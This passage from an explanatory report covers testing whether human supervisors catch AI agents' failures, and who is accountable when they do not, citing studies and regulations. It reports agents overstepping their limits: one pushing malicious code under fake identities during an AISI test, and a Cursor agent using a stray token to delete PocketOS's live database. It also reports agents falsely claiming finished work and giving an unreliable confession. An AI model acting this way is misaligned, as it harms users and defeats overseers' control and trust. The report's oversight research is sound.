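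A second reply is that some old skills have become unnecessary. Several of Anthropic's staff compared agents to earlier programming languages, which freed most programmers from managing memory by hand. One pointed out that most engineers no longer understand memory well as a result, but few would want to go back. Another questioned the idea of getting rusty, since it assumes that programming will one day return to how it was.

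The comparison works only if people no longer have to check the result. Programmers rarely inspect the machine instructions their compilers generate, because the translation is reliable. In 2025, more than half of Anthropic's surveyed staff said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. Agents have improved greatly since then, but 41% of the 203 developers in the 2026 survey still often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

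The evidence on programming skill is mixed for a similar reason. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people outside software did almost as well as software professionals, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who were more proficient in Python supervised more effectively. Anthropic measured whether users got what they wanted, while Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults and measured whether people dealt with them. Someone who can't program may be able to get a working program from an agent but be unable to see what is wrong with it.

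So a firm can let its staff lose a skill if nobody needs it to check the agent's work or to take over when the agent fails. The clerk can safely forget which menus to use when entering a payment on the bank's website, if someone can look them up. But the clerk still needs to recognise a suspicious invoice, because the firm relies on the clerk to catch frauds that its automatic rules miss. It is harder to decide whether the clerk should stay able to match invoices to orders by hand. The clerk seldom needs this skill to supervise, but if the agent is out of service for a week, someone has to process 200 invoices manually.

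## Testing whether supervisors can catch and correct failures

The building-supplies firm relies on its clerk to recognise suspicious invoices, but neither a year without incident nor the clerk's confidence shows that the clerk still can. The firm can test this by planting harmless faults in the agent's work and recording how the clerk responds. A missed fault can have several causes, so the firm should first work out what a supervisor needs to succeed.

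### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person does this effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. A firm can test whether its supervisors meet each one.

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | Question for the firm |
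|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would really prevent the harm | If we point out the bad payment, can the clerk stop it before the bank releases it? |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose that action | If we say that one payment today is bad, can the clerk find it with the usual screens? |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive, decide and follow through | Does the clerk find a similar fault on an ordinary afternoon, without warning? |
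| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, weighed sensibly against other duties | Does the clerk still stop the payment when doing so makes the firm late? |

Each question gives the clerk less help than the one before, so the first one the clerk fails suggests the cause. If the clerk can't stop a payment that someone has pointed out, training in fraud detection won't help. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to work, such as a broken stop button. Zhu and Cai likewise warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

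Self-control and intentions are harder to tell apart. A clerk who finds faults when warned but misses them otherwise may be tired or may care more about clearing the list. Comparing the clerk's performance at the start and end of a shift gives some evidence of fatigue, and comparing busy days with quiet ones gives some of competing pressures. Paperwork can be one such pressure. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must justify every override in a report may let a doubtful action through because they can't explain their doubt.

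Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Their odds of approving actions without close review were 2.8 times those of other developers, after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. The survey can't establish why, but it gives companies little reason to expect that warning emails will make developers much more careful.

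### Running a drill

Airports already test security screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they caught them. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same kind of test for people who supervise agents, and suggest that a missed fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

A firm could run a drill as follows:

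1. Write down who should catch which failures, and with what tools. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template that separates, for example, a hiring manager who checks each applicant's case from a technician who watches overall error rates. They need different planted faults.
2. Choose faults from real incidents and near misses. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, recommends keeping a verified reference copy and introducing one known error, so that nobody can later dispute what was wrong.
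3. Make each fault harmless. A planted payment could go to an account the firm owns, with the payment system set to remove it just before five o'clock whatever the clerk does.
4. Have a careful colleague try to find the fault using only the clerk's usual records. If they can't, the firm needs to fix the screen before it tests the clerk.
5. Tell staff that drills happen and how the firm will use the results, but not when. Include busy afternoons and the ends of long shifts.
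6. Add some unusual but genuine cases, such as a supplier that really has changed banks.
7. Let the clerk finish the whole response, then restore the records and explain what they caught and missed.

Testers can use the genuine cases to measure false alarms, as in tests of the agent. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests AI models as live supervisors of other agents, scores each model on the damage it prevents, minus a penalty for its interruptions. It also counts false alarms on runs that would have succeeded without intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists other measures that suit a drill, including the delay before detection, errors in identifying the cause, and effects that remain after the repair.

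| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection | The share of planted faults the clerk noticed, by type of fault |
| False alarms | The share of genuine payments the clerk stopped, and the resulting delay |
| Time to intervene | The time from the bad action until the stop took effect |
| Quality of the correction | Whether the clerk found the cause, looked for similar cases and avoided new errors |
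| Recovery | What was still wrong when the clerk declared the problem fixed |

### Where people lose the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues show why a drill should record more than the final result. Some of the faults they planted in an agent's code were silent, meaning the code still passed the checks supplied with the task. They followed all 71 of these through the participants' work.

| Stage | Faults that reached it |
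|---|---|
| The participant made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| A check addressed a relevant risk | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| The participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more by other routes, for a total of 28 of 71, or 39%. The biggest loss came from checking the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Judged only by the number of checks, participants would have seemed diligent in 92% of cases.

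Participants' self-assessments were no better a guide. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 faults they failed to fix. They did spend longer on the tasks in which they dealt with the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on the others.

Drills also change how supervisors perform. Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. All participants got this feedback, so part of the gain may have come from practice instead. Either way, a supervisor's first drill is probably the best guide to how they worked before being tested.

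Timing seems to matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a firm that plants faults close together will overestimate how alert its supervisors normally are.

The score depends heavily on which faults are planted. Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them, depending on the task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI companies, in which an AI system deliberately attempts sabotage, and recommends reporting detection by type of task as well as overall. It adds that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure the oversight a company achieves in real work. Planting faults in the normal payment list brings the test closer to real work, but the firm still has to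 guess which faults the agent will produce next.

### Twelve faults out of twenty

If the firm plants 20 bad payments over six months and the clerk notices 12, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the clerk's true detection rate is 36% to 81%. At a true rate of 36%, the clerk would have a 2.5% chance of noticing 12 or more, and at 81%, a 2.5% chance of noticing 12 or fewer. The calculation assumes that the bad payments are equally hard to spot and that noticing one doesn't change the chance of noticing another.

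The firm therefore can't tell whether the clerk catches most bad payments or only a little over a third. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side would take around 90 faults, or more than two years at this rate. The firm also can't rank its staff. If a colleague noticed 16 out of 20, two equally good clerks would still differ by at least that much about 30% of the time by chance.

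Noticing a bad payment also isn't the same as preventing the harm.

| Result | Faults out of 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 12 | 36–81% |
| Stopped before five o'clock | 9 | 23–68% |
| Stopped in time and fully repaired | 7 | 15–59% |

The firm should plan around the last row and also compare detection rates by type of fault. If half of the planted payments were duplicates and the clerk noticed nine of those ten, then the clerk noticed only three of the ten payments to fraudulent accounts. The interval for that second rate is 7% to 65%, but the gap between the two types is large enough to act on.

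A full assessment also counts false alarms. The firm makes about 5,200 genuine payments in six months, so a clerk who wrongly cancelled 1% of them would have stopped 52, more than four for each planted fault they noticed.

### Why a clean record proves little

A firm can't tell whether its supervision works from the absence of incidents alone, because a year without incidents can mean that the clerk caught every bad payment, that the agent made none, or that nobody discovered the ones that went through.

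Suppose the agent makes one seriously harmful payment a year on average, at random times. A clerk who never looks at the list has a 37% chance of a year without an incident, and a clerk who prevents 60% of the harm has a 67% chance. So a clean year is less than twice as likely with the attentive clerk. If the firm discovers only half of the harm that occurs, the figures become 61% and 82%, and a clean year is even weaker evidence that the clerk is attentive. By contrast, a clerk who never looks would score zero in a drill with 20 faults.

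### A harmful change that a person stopped

A single success, even a dramatic one, is also weak evidence that supervisors can catch failures. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on a simulated hacking task, deliberately giving them open internet access and switching off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused the change. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

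The people who reviewed the change met Sterz and colleagues' conditions unusually well. A maintainer could stop the change by withholding approval, the proposed code was open to inspection, and nobody on the project had asked for the agent's help or stood to gain from its success. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), an outside student first raised the alarm, then began to have doubts when the agent argued back through its accounts. The student settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment.

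The institute's own supervision did less well. Its staff could stop the agents and ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity took place between July 25 and July 28, and the alert came from general security monitoring rather than a monitor built to watch the test. The staff could have intervened days earlier if they had known. In effect, the project's in-the-loop approval stopped a failure that the institute's on-the-loop supervisors had not yet noticed.

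The case is good evidence that a reviewer can resist a persistent agent when they hold a real veto and can test its claims independently, but it gives no useful estimate of how often reviewers do so. One success in one trial is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed, which is the right response when nobody has checked whether a clean record is accurate.

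### Measures tested on AI agents and plans

Giving Yan's participants fewer prompts, the most obvious way to preserve their attention, did not lead them to block more overreach. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies, assuming that each prompt made the next approval more likely. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, and the paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. The simulation also supports capping total payments as well as single ones, because an attack that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded without a cap on the total and never succeeded with one.

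Deliberate pauses make a person think before they can continue. The idea came from medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

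People who answered questions about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but they did significantly better only than the group given what-if questions, not than the group with no pause. Answering both kinds of questions was no better. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the group given them did worst. The paper's adjusted analysis also conflicts with its raw figures, because it reports lower odds of an accurate judgment with the assumptions questions than with none. Studies of other AI advice are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites experiments in which forced reflection reduced automation bias, and one with 373 people in which three versions of forced reflection failed on psychiatric risk decisions. A firm could reasonably add a question about assumptions to its few most serious approvals, but shouldn't rely on it.

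The most encouraging result is the improvement after feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. A firm that runs drills may get this benefit at little extra cost if it tells supervisors what they missed.

### Measures borrowed from other fields

Mitchell and colleagues listed many other measures, mostly adapted from research on automation and human attention, but did not test them on people who supervise agents.

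Breaks and rotation address fatigue, which is why airports move X-ray screeners to other posts after short spells. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a stimulating task and some autonomy help people stay attentive, so a clerk might alternate between watching payments and calling suppliers. Rotation is more disruptive in agent supervision than in baggage screening, where each bag is a new case. Someone who takes over an agent halfway through a task doesn't know what it has done, so the outgoing supervisor needs to hand over the agent's current state, open questions and recent errors.

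Regular unaided work is meant to preserve skill. Pilots use simulators to practise handling failures they may never meet in flight. The clerk could process one day's invoices by hand each month, with a few planted forgeries among them. This would give some practice and show whether the clerk can still recognise a forgery without the agent. Nobody has established how much practice is enough.

Adding a second reviewer for large payments helps much less if each reviewer relaxes because the other is checking. Two people who each catch 60% of bad payments independently will together catch 84%. If their individual rates fall to 40%, they will together catch 64%, barely more than one attentive reviewer would alone. Second reviews also take time from people who may already have too many payments to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers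 linked AI-assisted coding to a heavier reviewing burden, which led to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews. A firm should reserve second reviews for payments it could not afford to lose.

The second reviewer will add more if they review the case independently. At the firm, they would receive the invoice, the order and the supplier's file, and record a decision before seeing the agent's explanation or the clerk's verdict. Sterz and colleagues point out that seeing a system's output first draws people towards evidence that agrees with it. Independent review can't help if both reviewers rely on the same false record, so one of them should still phone the supplier.

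Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the supervisor's role from the roles of people who benefit when the agent's work is approved, and to remove output targets that discourage careful checking. They warn that planted faults are a form of workplace surveillance. A firm could reuse the results in performance reviews, and supervisors who know their scores count may learn to spot planted faults instead of real ones. With intervals as wide as 36% to 81%, the scores would be a poor basis for such reviews.

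A firm can use drills to test whether any of these measures works for its own staff, but only if it can plant enough faults. It would need about 80 faults without the measure and another 80 with it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80%. A large company could spread those across many supervisors in a few months. At 40 faults a year, the building-supplies firm would need four years, so it would do better to use its drills to find particular weaknesses, such as a stop button that responds too slowly or a type of fraud that the clerk never notices.

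## Assigning accountability for actions nobody approved

Even a clerk who does well in drills will miss some bad payments. Under on-the-loop control, nobody approved those payments, but the supplier, the auditor and perhaps a regulator will still want to know who is accountable for them.

### Four meanings of accountability

"Accountable" can mean four different things, and for a single bad payment they may apply to different people:

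- A person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do.
- A person is responsible for preventing it if that was their job and they had the means to do it.
- A person has to explain it if someone else is entitled to know what happened and why.
- A person or company is legally liable for it if a court or regulator can make them pay compensation or a penalty.

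Suppose the clerk gets a permission prompt for the $8,400 payment to the fraudster and approves it. The clerk helped cause the loss, had the job of preventing it and can explain the decision. But legal liability falls mainly on the firm, which still owes the real supplier $8,400 no matter who clicked "approve".

Now suppose the agent submits the payment itself while the clerk is in a meeting, and the bank releases it at five o'clock. The clerk made no decision about this payment, but other people made the decisions that let it through, some of them months earlier.

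| Decision | Who might have made it | What they would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| To have an agent make payments | The owner | Why the savings justified the risk |
| To let it pay changed accounts without approval | The finance manager | Why no rule blocked the payment |
| Which cases to test | The accountant who wrote the tests | Whether the tests included a forged change of account |
| Who would watch, and when | The office manager | Why nobody covered for the clerk |
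| When to open the payment list that day | The clerk | Whether they told anyone about the meeting |

Most of the responsibility for preventing errors has moved from the clerk to the people listed higher in the table. The owner of a small firm may have made the first four decisions alone, but in a large company a different department may have made each one, and each department can plausibly argue that another should have caught the error. Naming one person for each decision, and one owner for the agent as a whole, makes that argument harder to sustain.

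The payment also becomes harder to explain. A clerk who approved it could describe what they saw and why they accepted it. If nobody approved it, nobody had a reason for accepting it, and the firm has to work out what happened from its records.

Legal liability shifts least when an agent acts without approval. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, although no employee had approved the advice. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company that blames its agent should expect them to reject the argument too.

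*Humans are Still Responsible When AI Causes Damage* (Hulio, 2026) discusses OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Hulio, who runs an AI company, wants companies to disclose such failures, but argues that they can't treat disobedience as a known property of agents and then use it as an excuse. An agent's disobedience may explain an incident, but people chose the agent's tools and permissions.

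### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight cover only high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They don't cover paying suppliers, but they would apply if the building-supplies firm opened a branch in Ireland and had a second agent screen job applicants and email the rejections.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisors must be able to:

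- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- bring the system to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

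Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action, so on-the-loop control can satisfy both. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

A stop button alone would not be enough. If the recruitment agent emails each rejection as soon as it scores the applicant, the supervisor can prevent the next rejection but cannot disregard one already sent. The supervisor can reverse it only by writing to the applicant again, which doesn't help once someone else has the job. Holding the emails until the next morning would make compliance much easier to argue. A supervisor who needs a manager's permission to pause the agent probably lacks the required authority, and one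 who has 3,000 applications to watch probably lacks the required support.

This is an interpretation of the text that courts haven't tested, because the duties don't apply yet. The hardest question will be what "effectively" means. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, or expressly requires anyone to measure the share they do catch. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline*.

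A firm can also take on the provider's duties without intending to. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, a company becomes the provider of an AI system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A firm that buys a general office agent and uses it to screen applicants must therefore meet the design requirements of Article 14 itself. The original developer must help, unless it had clearly specified that the system should not be made high-risk.

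The EU postponed these rules days before they were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in recruitment, education or migration | December 2, 2027 |
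| AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates | August 2, 2028 |

Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Decisions about people under the GDPR

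The recruitment agent already falls under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The invoice agent mostly pays companies, so this right would rarely apply to its decisions.

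A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token human check doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. An approver who accepts nearly everything the agent recommends may therefore give the firm little legal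 protection.

On-the-loop control is in an even weaker position. A supervisor who watches a list of rejections and can reverse any of them has usually not considered each applicant before the rejection takes effect. Those decisions probably rest solely on automated processing, even though this arrangement might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. The firm would have to qualify for one of the exceptions or have someone properly consider each proposed rejection. It could still let the agent invite clearly qualified applicants to an interview without waiting for review.

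In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so firms should check the current text. Data protection regulators in France, the UK and Spain have also commented on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has no equivalent of Article 14 for agents, but its guidance is more specific about who should do what. Although IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, updated in May and June) is voluntary, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

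IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and which data the agents may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams look for ways to attack them. Users follow the policies and report problems. In one of IMDA's examples, PwC Singapore uses agents to draft research sections of internal reports. The owner of that use case is accountable for whether it is appropriate and properly supervised. The technical team is accountable for design and monitoring, and the specialist who relies on a draft is accountable for checking it, but not for the choice of model.

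IMDA also wants every agent to have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If one agent supervises the invoice agent and another supervises that one, the chain still has to end with a person, or the firm's records won't identify anyone who is accountable. Users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, so a clerk who can't edit supplier records couldn't authorise the agent to edit them. The organisation should also record each delegation.

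IMDA recommends that the system refuse actions by default when supervisors are unreachable. Under that rule, the building-supplies firm's five o'clock batch would not have gone out unless the clerk had opened the payment list that afternoon. The fraudulent payment would not have left during the clerk's meeting, though some genuine suppliers would have waited an extra day for their money.

The framework also covers vendors. A firm should specify in its contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and reconsider the deployment if unacceptable gaps remain. The contract may let the firm recover a loss from the vendor, but it doesn't change what the firm owes its supplier.

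### The moral crumple zone

Even when duties are clearly divided on paper, blame after an accident may not follow that division. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people around automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, a nearby person may take the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects both the system and the company behind it.

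One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The operators thought the valve had closed because of an indicator light, but the light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. Many accounts blamed operator error, although the operators were acting on a misleading panel. The clerk would face the same problem if the screen showed "payment cancelled" as soon as the agent sent the request, before the bank had confirmed the cancellation.

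The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is closer to on-the-loop supervision. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board to watch and take over. US accident investigators found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone. They also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

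The case also shows the limits of Elish's idea, because the driver could have watched the road and braked. A person who had a real chance to prevent harm and didn't take it deserves some of the blame, even if the employer deserves more. The person deserves much less blame if the employer didn't provide the conditions for effective oversight, such as a workload that let them pay attention.

### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable

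Elish is mainly concerned with blame after a failure, whereas Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm before anything goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. The research suggested that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as telling good recommendations from bad ones. Green concluded that the policies legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

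A firm might refuse to buy a recruitment agent if the vendor admits that it wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the vendor adds that a person supervises every decision, the product sounds much safer, even if that person catches no more than Anthropic's testers did. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that in Article 14 the EU relies on human oversight without evidence that it works.

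Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

Parts of this argument have good replies. Much of Green's evidence concerns people who received algorithmic advice on individual cases, and performance varies with the task. Yan's participants, for example, blocked nearly 60% of an assistant's unrequested actions. People also do more than catch errors. A rejected applicant who can reach a person with the power to change the decision may supply facts that no supervisor could have found on a screen. A legal right to training and support also gives a clerk grounds to object when a manager assigns them twenty agents. These are reasons to keep people involved, but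 a supervisor's presence doesn't prove that a system is safe.

The case for placing the main duties on organisations is stronger. The firm decides whether to deploy the agent, how many people supervise it and how much else they have to do. It also keeps the savings, can buy insurance and can see patterns across thousands of payments. The clerk can affect only what happens in the last few hours. One objection is that people may become careless if they never face consequences, but a firm can still hold staff to tasks they can realistically do, such as opening the list on time and reporting faults. Another is that a company under pressure from regulators may shift blame to the clerk, for instance by requiring them to sign off each day's payment list. This is harder to prevent, because the company usually controls the records.

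The AI Act does part of what Green proposes. Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, not on the individual supervisor. Under Article 27, public bodies and some companies must also describe their oversight measures before first using certain high-risk systems, and notify a regulator. But the Act doesn't require them to prove that the measures work or to obtain public approval, both of which Green would require.

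### The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent deleted its live database on April 24, 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry). The company's founder described the incident in detail the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The hosting company, Railway, published its own account a few days later (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

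The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging (test) environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and its backups appeared to have gone too.

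PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account, including the power to delete volumes. Crane wrote that nobody at PocketOS knew this. The agent could therefore do anything that any credential it could find allowed, whether or not its task required it.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, taking 30 minutes once its chief executive and Crane were in contact, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

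Nobody watching the agent could have noticed the command and stopped it in nine seconds. A delay would have made supervision possible. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that someone deleted through its website, but the programming interface, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

| Party | What it controlled | What could have prevented or limited the damage |
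|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Its files, tokens and backups | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach, and a recent backup with another provider |
| Cursor | The program running the agent | Holding the command until a person approved it |
| Railway | The programming interface and its tokens | A delay before deletion, and tokens limited to particular actions |
| Anthropic | The model | Training it to ask before deleting something outside its task |

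The parties disagree about several points, including the scope of Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that every token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project and environment, but conceded that the process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. A token limited to the staging environment should have blocked the deletion. But if PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, one limited to the live environment might still have allowed the deletion, because that limit doesn't restrict which actions a token permits there.

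Their accounts of the backups also differ. Crane believed that Railway stored the only backups inside the deleted volume. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable on screen. Even so, Crane reported waiting more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible, so he couldn't take the disaster backups into account when deciding what to do on Saturday morning.

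It is also unclear who gave the agent its access. Railway's chief executive, quoted by Leib, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* likewise attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code. But in Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts, the agent found the token on its own. PocketOS was responsible for where it kept the token, but apparently never decided to let the agent use it.

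Crane argued that Cursor's advertised safeguards against destructive commands had failed. Crane didn't report whether PocketOS had Cursor set to ask before running commands, which matters a great deal in dividing responsibility between PocketOS and Cursor. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article quoted neither.

The agent's "confession" was the most widely shared part of the story. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed and had violated every principle it was given. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model generated it afterwards. It also misapplied one of the rules it quoted, which prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program for tracking changes to code, and so didn't cover deleting a Railway volume.

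The agent caused the deletion in the sense that its command erased the data. But it can't compensate the rental businesses or redesign Railway's tokens, so people and companies must bear the other three kinds of accountability. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Tom's Hardware interpreted Railway's post as admitting some culpability. Such an admission doesn't amount to accepting legal liability, which would depend on the contracts between the companies and the law that governs them.

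### Records that make responsibility traceable

Better records would have settled several of these disputes quickly. A firm needs six kinds of records and has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong.

| Record | What to keep | What it settles after a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One person for each agent, a deputy, and the dates they held the role | Who has to explain the payment |
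| Permission history | Each credential and limit, with who granted or changed it, when and why | Who let the agent pay changed accounts |
| Trace | Tool calls and results, with the versions of the model and its instructions | What the agent did, and with what information |
| Alerts | When each one appeared, who received it and when they opened it | Whether anyone could have known in time |
| Interventions | Each stop, correction and repair, with the reason | What the supervisor did about it |
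| Authority to stop | Who may pause the agent without asking, and when they last rehearsed it | Whether the supervisor could have acted |

The permission history should list the credentials an agent can access as well as those the firm meant to give it. If PocketOS had searched the agent's working files for stored tokens and tested what each could do, it would have found the token for its domains.

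In one of IMDA's examples, a company can trace responsibility for payments that nobody approved individually because it can show who approved the limits on them. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digitally signed authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the authorisation, and a tamper-proof log records every step, including any action the hardware blocks.

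Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Many firms will need to keep them longer, because an auditor may not examine a payment until the following year. Data protection law limits how long firms can keep personal information, so a firm should decide in advance which parts of a trace it needs.

Records can also create a moral crumple zone. If a log shows that the clerk opened the payment list at ten past two and the fraudulent payment went out at five, the clerk looks careless. The firm should therefore save the list as it appeared on the clerk's screen, and record how many other agents the clerk was supervising and any earlier requests for help. The clerk should have access to these records too.

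The firm can test its records by asking someone outside the team to trace a three-month-old payment that nobody approved. That person should be able to find out who allowed the agent to make such payments, what the tests covered, who was on duty and whether they could have stopped the payment. If the only name they find is that of the clerk who was watching, the firm hasn't recorded who made the earlier decisions.
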